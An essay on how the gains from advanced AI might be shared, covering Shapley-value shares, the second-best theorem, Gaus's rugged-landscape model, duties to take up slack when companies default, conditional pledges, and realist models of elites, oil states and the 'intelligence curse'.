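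The premise is largely true, since developers train language models on enormous quantities of text that other people wrote, but it is much harder to derive a percentage from it. Suppose a model earns $12 billion and would earn nothing if it lacked text, capital or engineers. The providers of each could then claim responsibility for the whole $12 billion, and the three claims would add up to $36 billion. The Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for dividing such a sum, pays each party its average contribution over every order in which the parties could join. Here it gives each of them a third. But if capital and engineers count as one party, because one company brings both, the share for text rises to half. If chipmakers count as a fourth party, it falls to a quarter. Sanders's announcement gives no reason for choosing half over a third or a quarter.

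Competition may already give the public the value of its knowledge through cheap AI services. Much of the text used to train AI models is open to every developer, and an advantage that all competitors have tends to reach customers as lower prices. On this reasoning, any unusual profits come from something that rivals lack, such as better chips or secret methods. The reasoning fails if only a few companies can afford to train the best models, because they can then charge for the value of knowledge they did not create. So the public's claim is strongest for profits well above an ordinary return, in a market that few companies can enter.

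It also applies to more than AI. A drug company or a bridge builder relies on centuries of inherited knowledge, yet few people conclude that the public should own half of either. Defenders can reply that AI developers copy people's work wholesale and then sell a product that competes with the people who made it. That is a good reply, but it changes the argument. If the complaint is that companies used particular people's work, those people have the claim, and a licence fee for authors, artists and programmers fits it better than a payment to everyone. Such a fee would mostly benefit prolific writers in languages common on the web, and a child who has written nothing would get nothing. An equal payment makes more sense if knowledge is an inheritance that belongs to every living person, whatever they have added to it.

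An inheritance from humanity doesn't belong to Americans alone, however. According to Sanders's office, a 5 per cent annual dividend from a $7 trillion fund would pay more than $1,000 to everyone in America. The same $350 billion a year, divided among the world's roughly 8.2 billion people, would come to about $43 each. The office compares its proposal with the funds of Norway and Alaska, but the oil behind those funds lay within their own territory. The comparison supports public ownership of a public resource, but it doesn't show that one country owns the resource in this case.

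Someone could defend a payment to Americans in other ways. American taxpayers paid for much of the research behind AI, which would justify a return to them but wouldn't explain why the rest of the world should get nothing for its knowledge. Another defense is that only Congress can compel these companies, and Congress answers to American voters. This may be a sound reason to pass a national scheme first, but it concerns what is politically possible, so Estlund's argument applies to it. The fact that Congress will never pay a dividend to people in Malawi doesn't show that they have no claim to one.

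Sen's method can make some progress even while these grounds are in dispute. A modest public share is better than none according to need, Rawls's principle and the collective-knowledge argument, but worse than none on Nozick's view. The appeal to investors' risk is compatible with a charge on profits that far exceed what the risk required. The first three grounds differ on who should receive the money. Need favours the poorest people anywhere, Rawls's own version of his principle favours the poorest within the country, and the collective-knowledge argument favours an equal payment to everyone in the world. A reformer could therefore conclude that some sharing is better than none long before settling who should receive it.

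### When part of an ideal is worse than none

Even people who have an ideal can go wrong by copying as much of it as they can. The theorem of the second best, published by the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster in 1956, shows why. An ideally efficient economy satisfies a list of conditions. If one of them cannot hold, the best outcome still available generally requires departing from the others too, even though people could still meet them. An economy that meets more of the conditions may therefore be worse than one that meets fewer.

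The town illustrates the same logic. Suppose its ideal has two conditions: the town charges half of the owners' extra income, and neighbouring towns do the same so that owners gain nothing by leaving. If the neighbours refuse, most of the capital leaves at a charge of half, and $0.8 million of extra income remains in the town. At a charge of a quarter, less capital leaves and $3.2 million remains.

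| Town's charge | Neighbours charge half | Ideal conditions met | Payment to each resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Yes | Two | $15,000 |
| Half | No | One | $4,000 |
| A quarter | No | None | $8,000 |

The scheme that meets neither condition pays twice as much as the scheme that meets one. In Estlund's example, people are the obstacle. In a society of very impartial people, it might be best to have no institutions that let victims of injustice claim compensation, because claiming encourages people to think selfishly. But abolishing those institutions in a society of ordinary people could be a disaster.

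The theorem defeats the strategy of introducing an ideal piece by piece, but it doesn't defeat Simmons's view, because he asks whether a step leads towards the ideal, not whether it resembles it. It does make Sen's approach somewhat harder to apply. Because an easily recognised injustice may be preventing a worse one, his reformer has to compare whole packages of institutions, including how each part behaves when the others are missing.

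### Gaus's rugged landscape

Gaus (2018), a reply to critics of his book *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, turns these interactions into a model of the search for justice. Every possible society is a point on a map, with similar societies close together and height showing how just each one is. The ideal is the highest peak. Gaus insists that this is more than a metaphor, because he takes the structure from Stuart Kauffman's NK model, which biologists use for the fitness of organisms. N is the number of parts and K is the number of other parts that affect how each one works. If K is zero, the ground slopes smoothly and anyone who keeps climbing reaches the top. As K rises, a change to one part alters the effects of others, and the ground breaks up into separate peaks. A climber can then reach a local peak that is far below the highest one, but where every small change makes things worse.

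Similar schemes for sharing AI gains can differ greatly in how well they work, because a scheme has many parts that affect one another. There are six parts, and with only three options for each there are 729 possible schemes. A high charge, for example, may work well with a strong tax office and badly with a weak one.

Gaus illustrates the problem with four areas of decision: public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs. Markets (M), bureaucracies (B) or democratic votes (D) can govern each one, which gives 81 possible societies. A democratic socialist lives in BMMM, where officials supply public goods and markets do the rest. She scores it 50 for justice and her ideal, DMDD, 100. Letting voters decide on public goods gives DMMM, which is closer to the ideal, but its score drops to 40 if wealthy people can buy elections. Letting officials set incomes gives BMBM, which is further from the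 ideal than DMMM but scores 60. She has to choose between more justice now and a move towards the ideal. Gaus calls this "The Choice" and thinks it becomes almost certain to arise as the parts of a society and the links between them multiply.

He argues that if followers of Rawls always take the improvement near at hand, the ideal doesn't affect their choices, but if they let it guide them, they must sometimes make society less just on purpose. His argument leaves room for believing in an ideal, but not for expecting it to guide reform without such losses of justice.

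### A better scheme that is harder to reach

Three imaginary schemes, separate from the two taxes compared earlier, show what could be lost by following the guidance. The status quo scores 45 for justice. Scheme C scores 55 and can start at once, but it permanently blocks scheme A, which scores 60. The only way to reach A is through scheme B, which scores 40.

A reformer who always takes the best next step chooses C and stays there. Simmons's reasoning favours B, provided that B is permissible and A lies on the way to full justice. Whether B is worth it depends partly on time. Suppose society spends b years at B before reaching A, and that we can add up scores year by year. Over T years, C totals 55T and the route through B totals 40b + 60(T − b). These are equal when T = 4b, so if society spends ten years at B, that route has the higher total only after forty years, counted from the start.

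That calculation assumes that society is sure to get from B to A. If it has a probability p of getting there and otherwise stays at B, the long-run average is 60p + 40(1 − p), which is above 55 only when p is above 0.75. Even at a probability of 0.9, it takes sixty years to make up for ten years at B. Adding scores also ignores who bears the loss. Some people who live through B will die before A arrives. If B makes the poorest people poorer, it may fail Simmons's tests, which require steps to be permissible and to tackle the worst injustices first.

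The example refutes the rule of always taking the best next step, but it doesn't show that reformers need an ideal, since A scores 60 and could be very far from perfect. Someone using Sen's method can compare the path through B with the path that ends at C if she looks beyond the next step. An ideal may still help her to notice A. A reformer who ranks only the bills before parliament would not know that C had blocked anything.

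### Whether a small public stake leads to a larger one

The same problem could arise with a government that can get a 5 per cent public stake in the big AI companies but would like a much larger one. At the valuation from Sanders's office, that stake would be worth $700 billion, and a 5 per cent dividend on it would pay each American about $100 a year.

The small stake might lead to the larger one. Officials would learn how to value the companies and vote their shares, and voters would see that the companies survived. People who receive a payment have a reason to ask for more. A percentage stake also grows with the gains, so if the companies became ten times as valuable, the $100 would become $1,000 without another vote.

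But owners could present the 5 per cent as a final settlement and demand a promise of no further charges. A small payment might calm public anger that would otherwise have led to a larger reform. The stake also gives the state a reason to keep share prices high, so it might treat the companies leniently. This effect should be weak at first, because if a profits tax takes $100 from a company, a public holding of 5 per cent loses $5 while the treasury gains $100. The effect is stronger if the people who receive dividends don't benefit from the tax.

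Suppose the small stake scores 55 and the status quo scores 45, and that anyone who refuses the small stake stays at 45 unless the larger one arrives. If the larger stake scores only 60, refusing makes sense when the chance of winning it is above two thirds. If it scores 100, a chance above 18 per cent is enough. Both figures assume that accepting the small stake rules out the larger one. If accepting only halves the chance, the thresholds rise to 80 and 31 per cent. So the case for holding out depends mainly on how much better the larger stake would be, which is also the hardest of these numbers to estimate.

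Careful drafting can make a small stake less likely to block a larger one. The law can avoid promising that the stake is final and can set a date for reviewing it. The definition of who receives the dividend needs particular care, because once 340 million Americans receive a payment, each of them loses if the law later extends it to people abroad. A reformer who takes the claims of foreigners seriously has a reason to include them from the start, even with a very small portion. This is one decision that calls for some early idea of the just share, though not a complete theory.

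### Accepting a loss now

Defenders of Sen's approach can accept the arithmetic and still refuse to go through B. The loss at B is immediate and follows from a change that people understand fairly well, while the gain at A depends on guesses about a society that nobody has seen. Gaus supplies much of the support for this reply. He points out that social science draws mostly on experience of markets for goods and incomes, so its predictions about very different institutions are weak. He also expects people to revise their view of the ideal as they approach it, and perhaps to find that they have passed it.

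*Political idealism leads us astray*, an essay from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, concludes that people can "just go up", improving on present conditions, or gamble that later benefits will make up for clear moral harms now, which they should do only if they are very sure of their ideal. The essay's author once used a stateless society as a political guide but no longer does.

The highest estimate among many distant schemes is also likely to be too high. Suppose ten distant schemes would all really score 50, and estimates of their scores are typically off by about 10 points in either direction. The scheme with the highest estimate will appear to score about 65 on average, because its error is the most favourable. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. If A's score of 60 came from picking the most attractive of many distant schemes, its true score may well be lower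 than C's. The nearby scheme is less prone to this error because people can estimate its score more accurately.

But judgements about nearby options can also be wrong. Weinberg's *A Little Reality is a Dangerous Thing* reviews evidence that people favour existing arrangements merely because they exist and tend to assume that others get what they deserve. In one experiment he cites, people tended to think that a lottery winner had worked harder than a loser, even though they knew the draw was random. People also lower their expectations to match what is available. Someone who learns that a worldwide dividend has no chance may decide that a national one was fairer all along. Scores of 45 for the status quo and 55 for C could therefore both be too high, and more study of present conditions wouldn't necessarily reveal the error.

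Hendrix proposes a compromise in which reform may logically depend on some implicit idea of a just society, but reformers should begin with the injustices they already know how to reduce. One of his reasons is that power shapes people's beliefs about society, including philosophers' beliefs, so a detailed picture of the ideal may carry the bias of the society that produced it. His compromise fits the evidence on AI gains better than the strict version of either view, because the different grounds for a public share all support some sharing over none but differ on almost everything else.

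Weinberg would still use ideals to suggest experiments, and experiments can reduce the losses from going through B. A government that suspects A is better than C could try B in one region for five years. Far fewer people would bear the loss, and the government would learn something about what comes after B before committing everyone else. The trial helps only if C is still available when it ends. If owners will accept C this year but not later, the government would lose the chance to choose C by waiting for better information.

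## What is owed when others do not pay

A trial can show a government how well a scheme works, but not what those who pay owe once others refuse. Suppose six AI companies agree to give 60 units of money to poor households, and everyone accepts that a fair share is 10 units each. Two companies pay. The other four could afford to pay but don't, so the households get 20 units. Philosophers call the missing 40 units the slack. Either the two companies that paid have done their part, or each owes another 20 units to make up the slack.

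### Murphy's case for 10 units

The best-known case for 10 comes from Liam Murphy's *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), which distinguishes duties not to harm, which each person has individually, from duties to help, which belong jointly to everyone in a position to help. Each person's part of a joint duty is a fair share of the whole task, so someone who complies should never have to sacrifice more than she would if everyone complied. Murphy thinks complaints about heavy demands do little more than defend the status quo, and his principle would allow charging each company 500 units if full compliance called for it. It only rules out charging two companies more because four others paid nothing.

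The principle limits how much a payer must sacrifice, but not how much good the payer must do. If the two companies could supply AI services worth 30 units to the households at a cost of 10, the principle would not excuse them from doing so. *The limits of nonideal duties* (2024), a partial defence of Murphy, argues that his view, read correctly, can require people to do as much for third parties as a duty to take up the slack would, or more.

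Critics usually reply with a rescue case in which Jane and John come upon two drowning children, each could easily save one, and John refuses. Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, reports that Murphy accepts the implication that Jane has no duty to save the second child. According to Kugelberg and Stemplowska, in *Partial Compliance Theory*, Murphy thinks his principle may not apply to some special emergencies but would apply to repeated ones. Poverty is more like a repeated emergency than a single accident, so the exception probably wouldn't help the households.

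Kugelberg and Stemplowska also ask when we divide the task. If ten adults stand around a pond with ten children in it, each owes one rescue. If five adults leave, we could divide the task again, so that the remaining five owe two each. Murphy has to fix the shares at some moment, and no moment is obviously the right one when people arrive one by one. The shares also can't stay fixed, because if one adult saves all ten children, nobody thinks that the other nine still owe a rescue. Other people's conduct can therefore shrink a person's duty, and it is hard to see why their conduct could never enlarge that duty.

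The results can be odd, as in the example of the six companies. If four of them had gone bankrupt, the other two would each owe 30 under full compliance, provided they could afford it. If the four merely refuse to pay, the other two each owe 10. The households would get 60 units in the first case and 20 in the second, though they need the money just as much in both.

### Duties to other payers and duties to recipients

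Murphy's principle fits some joint projects well. Suppose the 60 units paid for a laboratory that only the six companies use. The companies would then owe their payments to one another. A company that had paid its 10 would have done everything it agreed to, and the four defaulters could hardly complain that it hadn't covered their shares.

Unlike the companies, the households aren't partners who share the cost. The philosopher Anja Karnein argues that what the companies owe the households is a separate issue from what they owe one another. The two payers can owe a charge of 30 even if it is unfair to them. The essay *fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008) argues against Murphy that if the payers shouldn't suffer for other people's moral failings, neither should the recipients, who would suffer much more.

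David Miller (2013), in *Taking up the slack?*, considers groups in which all members know their fair share and could pay it, but some shirk. Fukuma (2022) reports in *Should We Take Up the Slack?* that Miller thinks justice requires people to pay exactly their fair share, and that the defaulters alone are responsible for the remaining injustice. Part of his reason is that defaulters are moral agents. Unlike a fallen tree that blocks a rescuer's path, a company that refuses to pay can be blamed, and he thinks it wrong to pass its costs to others. He still accepts a humanitarian duty to give more when the burden isn't excessive.

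Stemplowska replies that people don't normally refuse to help victims because somebody else is to blame. She and Kugelberg imagine ten rabies patients in a hospital. Someone used a sick dog to infect five of them, and the other five came across an infected dog by chance. They argue that all ten deserve an equal chance of treatment. Stemplowska herself holds that anyone who can relieve dire need at reasonable cost has a duty of justice to take up the slack, and that others may enforce this duty.

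Fukuma compares these positions with that of L. Jonathan Cohen, who defended fair shares in 1981, and adds his own.

| View | What each payer owes | Status of the other 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen | 10 | Generosity beyond duty |
| Miller | 10 | A humanitarian duty that nobody may enforce |
| Fukuma | 10 | The company's choice, but the households may ask for its reasons and criticise them |
| Stemplowska | 30, if the need is dire and the cost reasonable | An enforceable duty |

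Fukuma objects that Stemplowska never specifies what counts as a reasonable cost. He adds that the burden of taking up slack accumulates, since a second gift of 5 per cent of income hurts a person more than the first. The burden less obviously grows this way for a company with thousands of units of profit, though a company that pays the shares of others has less to spend on its race against them.

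Murphy denied that charging people more than their fair share is unfair in the standard sense, because the demand applies to everyone alike. Horton compares this to a prison warden who promises extra rations for a month of extra work, then insists on a second month and defends himself by saying that he treats every prisoner the same way. The warden's demand is plainly unfair, and so is charging payers for defaulters. But unfairness comes in degrees, and other considerations can outweigh it. If only one of the six companies defaulted, the other five would pay 12 each, a small unfairness compared with serious need. Two payers would owe 30 each and a single payer would owe 60, so the unfairness grows as more companies default and may eventually outweigh the need.

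The right answer may also lie between 10 and 30. Suppose the households need 40 units for food and medicine, and the other 20 would make them more comfortable. Stemplowska's argument is about dire need, so the payers have to make up only the 20 units missing from the first 40, and each owes 20 in all. The answer is 10 if the companies owe the money for using other people's work, as in the collective-knowledge argument, because each company then has its own debt and isn't liable for anyone else's.

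### What the defaulters owe

The four defaulters each still owe 10 units even if the others cover for them. In *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, Finley (2023) holds that a defaulter wrongs both the people it fails to help and those who take up its slack. If the two payers give 30 each, they have a fairness complaint against the four, and full compensation would be 20 units to each payer. Following Karnein, Finley thinks the unfairness doesn't reduce what the payers owe the households but does affect the compensation the defaulters owe the payers.

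The defaulters might deny that they added to anyone's burden. Suppose each company can reasonably pay up to 20 units, so the two payers give 40 in total and the households are 20 short of the full 60. If any one of the four defaulters had also paid, three companies would have split the 60 and the first two would still have paid 20 each. Each defaulter can therefore say that its own default did not increase what the payers gave. Finley answers a similar puzzle by comparing it to voting. Everyone who votes for the winner helps to elect her, even though a single ballot almost never decides an election. Likewise, each default contributes to the payers' burden, even if no single default determines its size.

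Cohen's more practical worry is that people will be tempted to default if they know that the conscientious will make up the difference. Finley replies that a defaulter can't escape its duty by predicting that others will cover for it, but he has no answer if the worry is only about what people will be tempted to do. The worry is serious for the companies. If payers always cover the whole shortfall, the households get 60 units whether one company pays or six, so a company that cares about the households but not about its rivals has no reason to join.

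### When the defaulters are states

Governments face the same dispute. Miller's examples include national quotas for ocean fishing and targets for cutting greenhouse gases. If six governments each owe 10 units to a fund for poorer countries and only two pay, the argument from need applies as before and may be stronger, because each government can spread the extra cost over millions of taxpayers.

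But a state may not take up the slack for long. Finley describes how Italy's navy began a search-and-rescue programme after a boat carrying around 500 migrants sank off Lampedusa in 2013. Italy appealed to the rest of the European Union for help because of the cost. After a year, an operation run by the EU's border agency replaced the Italian one, and critics have faulted the new operation for putting border control ahead of rescue.

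Defaulters can sometimes undo the extra effort others make. A state that catches less than its quota may leave more fish for states that ignore theirs. A higher tax on AI profits can fail in the same way, as the town's charge of half did when its neighbours refused to match it. A duty to take up the slack makes sense only where extra effort still helps, as a larger payment into the fund would.

### Choosing rules for a world of defaulters

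Rawls looked for fair principles by imagining an "original position", in which people choose rules for their society without knowing who they will be in it. They assume full compliance, so they never have to decide who should cover for a defaulter. In *Nonideal Justice as Nonideal Fairness*, Arvan proposes a similar meeting for a world where people break the rules. Its members know in general what injustices exist, but not whether they will be victims, bystanders or culprits. They accept the duties that some theory of justice gives them, and weigh these against "nonideal costs", the costs of injustice and of reform that would not arise if everyone complied.

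Arvan thinks followers of Marx, Sen and even Nozick could use the method, because each can start from their own theory. Nozick wanted to restore property to whoever would have held it if nobody had committed an injustice. Where nobody can trace the history, he suggested a rough rule might be to organise society to benefit whichever group ends up worst off. A Nozickean would face the same difficulty if AI companies had wrongly used the work of millions of people and nobody could work out how much the companies owed each person.

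In the case of the six companies, a member of the meeting might turn out to own shares in a company that paid or in one that didn't, but if there are many households, she is more likely to belong to one of them. She would want food and medicine for the households and a limit on what payers must give, but she would have little reason to protect what the defaulters saved by not paying. She might therefore choose a rule under which payers cover urgent needs up to a ceiling and then recover the money from the defaulters. Someone who started from Nozick's theory would probably set a much lower ceiling. Arvan also argues that victims of injustice should have extra bargaining power within reform movements, in proportion to how oppressed they are, which would give the households more say over the ceiling.

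### Promising to pay if others do

A duty to take up the slack applies after others have defaulted, but companies can also try to prevent defaults by promising to pay if enough others do. Such conditional commitments would suit a plan like the one from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for all the leading laboratories to give 5 per cent.

Conditional promises produce payments only if someone is willing to start. Suppose company A will pay whatever happens, B will pay if one other company does, C if two others do, D if three, E if four and F if five. A pays, which brings in B, then C, and so on until all six pay. Now suppose C wants to see three others pay instead of two. A and B pay, C waits for a third, and the rest wait for C. Only two companies pay, although the other five companies' conditions are unchanged and all six would pay if they expected everyone else to. If A also waits for somebody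 else, nobody pays.

Companies that are waiting for others to pay can sign a contract that binds them only once a certain number have signed, so nobody risks paying alone. A higher number, or trigger, gives each company more reason to sign but makes the scheme easier to block. Say that each payment of 10 units makes all six companies 3 units better off, perhaps because the public becomes less hostile to the industry. If m companies pay, each payer gains 3m − 10, which is positive only if m is at least four. Under a trigger of six, if the other five companies sign, the sixth has a good reason to join them, because refusing would end the scheme and lose it a gain of 8. But any one company can then block the other five. If each company signs with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, all six sign only 53 per cent of the time and the scheme collects 32 units on average. A trigger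 of four collects about 54. Companies have less reason to sign under the lower trigger, because the scheme may go ahead without them, but even if the probability fell to 0.7 the average would be 35.

Waiting for others to pay may be wrong. On Murphy's and Miller's views, each company owes its 10 units whatever the others do, and households in dire need have an even stronger objection to the delay. A company can meet this objection by paying its 10 units at once and attaching conditions only to anything extra. Suppose the two payers each promise 5 more units for every other company that joins. If a third company joined, the households would receive 20 more units, 10 from that company and 5 from each of the first two, whereas under full slack-taking they would receive nothing more.

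Economists have tested in the laboratory whether people cooperate on condition that others do. In the best-known experiment, published in 2001, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr put students in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a common project. Each contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so the group received 1.6 tokens but the contributor got back only 0.4. If everyone contributed everything, each earned 32 tokens, but a student who kept everything while the other three contributed everything earned 44. The experimenters asked each student how much they would give for every average contribution by the others, and the answers could determine what the students were paid. About half the students gave more when the others gave more. Roughly 30 per cent were free riders, who gave nothing regardless of what the others gave.

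Later experiments have found the same types of people in different proportions. Martin Kocher and colleagues reported in 2008 that about four in five of their American participants were conditional cooperators, compared with fewer than half of those in Austria and Japan. In 2018 Christian Thöni and Stefan Volk reviewed 17 such studies, with more than 7,000 participants, and found that roughly three in five were conditional cooperators and one in five were free riders. Some of this cooperation may come from confusion. When Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues had people play with computers, which gain nothing from anyone's generosity, many still gave more when the computers gave more.

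Conditional cooperation also tends to decay, because many people give slightly less than the others' average. For example, a group might have one free rider and three people who each give 90 per cent of what the others gave on average in the previous round. If the three start by giving 10 tokens each, each sees an average of 6.7 and gives 6 in the next round, then 3.6, then 2.2.

Experiments on students with 20 tokens are weak evidence about company boards, which answer to shareholders and may have billions of dollars at stake. If companies resembled the participants in Thöni and Volk's review, a group of six would include at least one free rider about three times in four, which could be enough to start the decline in an informal pledge. A contract that takes effect only if all six sign gives even a selfish company a reason to sign, because it would be 8 units worse off if it refused. But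 once the others have paid, it gains by keeping its own 10 units, unless somebody can enforce the contract.

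## The view that only schemes backed by power will last

A contract among companies is only as strong as whoever can enforce it, and many political thinkers would say the same of any scheme. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that "Covenants, without the sword, are but words." He belongs to the tradition of political realism, which doubts that shared principles do much to restrain the strong. Realists would expect a scheme for sharing the gains from advanced AI to last only while the people who would benefit from ending it are unable to, or fear the consequences of trying.

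This view is about whether a scheme will last, not whether it is just, so a realist can think that workers deserve half of the gains and still expect them to get nothing.

### Why elites extended the vote

In the nineteenth century, the rich minorities who ran Western governments gave poor men the vote, although they knew that higher taxes would follow. In Britain, taxes rose from 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to almost 19 per cent in 1927. Staying in charge and paying off the poor whenever unrest threatened would have been cheaper, but *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the poor would not have believed that the payments would continue.

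Their model has a rich elite and a poor majority. A revolt by the poor could succeed only in some years, perhaps because of a war or a slump. In those years, the elite can either pay the poor a transfer or give them the vote, which lets the majority set taxes permanently. In other years, the elite have no reason to pay anything.

To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose a poor person receives 10 units a year without a transfer and 16 with the largest transfer the elite can manage. A revolution destroys part of the economy but leaves each poor person with 14 a year from then on. If people value each year's money at 90 per cent of the previous year's, revolution is worth 140 today, and the vote, which brings 16 every year, is worth 160. If dangerous years come at random, one year in ten, transfers that the elite pay only in those years are worth about 111. The poor would rather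 revolt, so the elite have to give them the vote to prevent a revolution. If four years in five are dangerous, the same transfers are worth about 149, so the poor accept them and the elite keep power.

People who can threaten the elite more often may win less power, because a frequent threat makes the elite's promises of transfers believable. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, introduced a welfare state decades before it became a full democracy in 1919. Labour movements were weaker in Britain and France, where elites extended the vote. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's 1832 reform, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow."

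Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later published a correction under the same title. According to *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment on that correction, they corrected the paper's central proposition. The original argument has a problem between the two extremes. If one year in five is dangerous, poor people who expect to get the vote in the next crisis will accept one more transfer now, because that prospect is worth about 145. The elite can therefore put off reform. But if they always put it off, the transfers are worth only 117 and the poor revolt. Neither policy is stable, so the choice between paying people and sharing power with them is less clear-cut than the original paper implied.

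The model also assumes that every revolution succeeds and that nobody can take the vote back. The historical evidence comes mainly from Britain, France, Germany and Sweden, where reform followed unrest closely. Acemoglu and Robinson consider other explanations, such as competition between parties, but point out that the British Conservatives lost the election of 1868 right after they extended the vote. Four countries are too few to settle the matter, especially as unrest was common in nineteenth-century Europe, but the timing fits the theory reasonably well.

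### Why the two sides can't agree on something better

According to the Coase theorem, people who can bargain freely and sign enforceable contracts will agree on whatever arrangement produces the most and then divide the proceeds, whoever held the legal rights at the start. A political version would imply that societies end up with efficient policies whoever is in power. Acemoglu rejects this in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) because the state can enforce contracts between private citizens, but no outside body can enforce bargains over power with the people who control the state.

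Suppose that automating an industry would raise its owners' income by 100 units a year and cut its workers' income by 30, and that the workers can block the change by striking. The owners could pay them 40 a year and still be 60 better off. But once the machines are running, a strike no longer hurts anyone, and the owners can stop paying. Workers who foresee this block the machines, and nobody gains. The commitment problem therefore harms the owners too, and they would benefit from any reliable way to bind themselves to keep paying.

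In its background paper for the 2024 economics prize, which Acemoglu and Robinson shared with Simon Johnson, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) argues that inefficient institutions often persist because of a commitment problem. The laboratory study *The Political Coase Theorem* provides some support for this, since participants reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if using them required transferring political power. Players in a laboratory have much less to lose than a ruling class, so the study supports the logic of the argument but is weak evidence of how often real elites behave this way.

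### A small model of owners and workers

The realist argument about AI is that owners will keep paying a transfer T only while T is no more than p × D, where p is the probability that workers' resistance would succeed and D is the damage it would then do to the owners. If p is 0.4 and D is 50, the owners expect to lose 20 by stopping, so they will keep paying a transfer of 20. If automation reduces p to 0.1, the expected loss falls to 5, and the owners will cut the transfer to 5 even if they signed a promise to pay 20.

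That result relies on a long list of assumptions:

- The owners act as one body, care only about money and consider only one period.
- They know p and D.
- Workers resist whenever the owners cut the transfer below p × D, and resisting costs the workers nothing.
- Resistance that fails does the owners no harm.
- Automation changes p but not D.
- Courts can't make the owners pay, and elections count for nothing.

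Relaxing these assumptions can hurt or help the workers. If resistance has a cost, the threat disappears sooner. Workers with a 0.1 chance of restoring a transfer of 20 can expect to gain only 2, so they won't strike if striking costs them 3. But if AI makes the owners ten times as rich and a successful revolt would destroy the same fraction of their wealth, D rises to 500 and the owners will pay up to 50. The workers then receive more money than before automation, but only a quarter of their earlier share of the owners' wealth. Owners who dislike risk would pay more, much as people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim.

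The same logic applies to the vote. In the earlier example, the elite shared power because a poor person would get 14 a year from a revolution and had only 10 without one. If better surveillance or weapons made any revolt so destructive that a poor person would get only 9 from it, the poor would never revolt, and the elite would offer them neither transfers nor the vote.

### AI and the comparison with oil states

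Drago and Laine (2025), in *The intelligence curse*, argue that states and large companies look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money as taxpayers, workers and customers, and they can threaten rulers' power through votes or revolt. AI that replaces labour removes the first reason and weakens the second. A government funded by a few AI companies gains nothing by educating people whom nobody will employ, and if it taxes those companies to pay for a basic income, it may fall behind rival states. Drago and Laine also cite OpenAI's decision to lift its limits on investors' profits.

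*The Intelligence Curse* compares this future with states that live off oil or minerals. According to the essay, the Democratic Republic of Congo has more than $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet about 73.5 per cent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. This is weak evidence, because untapped minerals bring in no income and the country has been through long wars. The essay's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, taken from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, is more useful. Between 1995 and 2014, each country had resource income of slightly over $8,000 a year per person, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the oil money.

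Eibl and Hertog (2024) trace the difference to threats against the regime. Oman's rulers faced an armed rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s and used welfare to win people over. *From Rents to Welfare* also compares oil-rich and oil-poor states around the world statistically and reaches the same explanation. This fits the realist view well, since the rulers shared their money when they felt threatened.

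The small model fits later events less well. It implies that the transfer should have shrunk as soon as the threat had passed, but public services kept improving for decades after the rebellion ended in the mid-1970s. Perhaps the rulers feared another rebellion, or perhaps the new schools and clinics created a group of officials and families who would have fought to keep them. Drago and Laine expect such concessions to be unstable because a regime can always return to repression, and they think AI will help rulers detect plots and defeat uprisings. Oman's experience doesn't refute their view, but it shows that a concession can outlast the emergency that produced it by more than thirty years.

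Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, conclude that handing over a large part of a country's oil wealth can prevent conflict, while handing over a small part can trigger it. Of the methods they compare, direct payments to people prevent conflict best. If AI profits work the same way, owners who share as little as they think they can get away with may be acting against their own interests.

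Researchers also disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over time, some as far back as 1800, and in 2011 reported no such effect. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the effect appears after the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil income that had gone to foreign companies. Their reply suggests that the danger depends on who receives the money. AI profits currently go to companies, so a state that took them over would look more like an oil state than a state that taxed them lightly would.

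Most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with strong democracies avoided this, according to a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti that Drago and Laine cite. Norway, the usual example, had been a stable democracy since 1905. The United States, the richest AI-producing democracy, is closer to Norway than to Equatorial Guinea in this respect. But Norway's citizens still work and pay taxes, and no state has ever been able to do without nearly all of its people's labour. Drago and Laine stress that AI, unlike oil, won't run out and may also replace soldiers and officials, so experience with oil could understate the problem.

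In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without the comparison. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not function without human participation. Each time an AI system replaces a worker, an official or an artist, people lose some influence, and the losses reinforce one another when companies that need fewer employees use their wealth to shape laws. This can happen without anyone planning to seize power. As with the labour share, much depends on whether any essential jobs remain that only people can do.

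Trammell and Patel argue that once machines no longer need workers, people without capital will have no wages to save from, while owners can reinvest their returns. The distribution of ownership at that moment could therefore last a very long time. Growiec and colleagues likewise conclude that only policies that apply to the ownership of capital, or the income from it, can keep reducing inequality as capital's share of income approaches 100 per cent. They don't ask whether owners would allow these policies to continue.

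### Securing ownership or rights while workers still have leverage

Realists conclude that the timing of a scheme matters more than its generosity. Workers whose resistance succeeds with probability 0.4 should not accept a promise of 20 a year, because the owners will pay only 5 after automation. They should use their leverage now to get something they will keep after the leverage is gone, such as company shares or a constitutional right to a share of profits.

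Shares have advantages over a yearly transfer. A parliament can end a transfer by leaving it out of the next budget, but taking away shares requires someone to act openly. If the public holds the same kind of shares as pension funds and wealthy investors, a rule that hurts the public as shareholders also hurts them. In the small model, ownership adds a cost that doesn't depend on strikes. Suppose seizing the public's shares would frighten other investors and so cost the owners 25 for certain. With the 5 they expect to lose through resistance, their total loss would be 30, which is enough to protect an income of 20.

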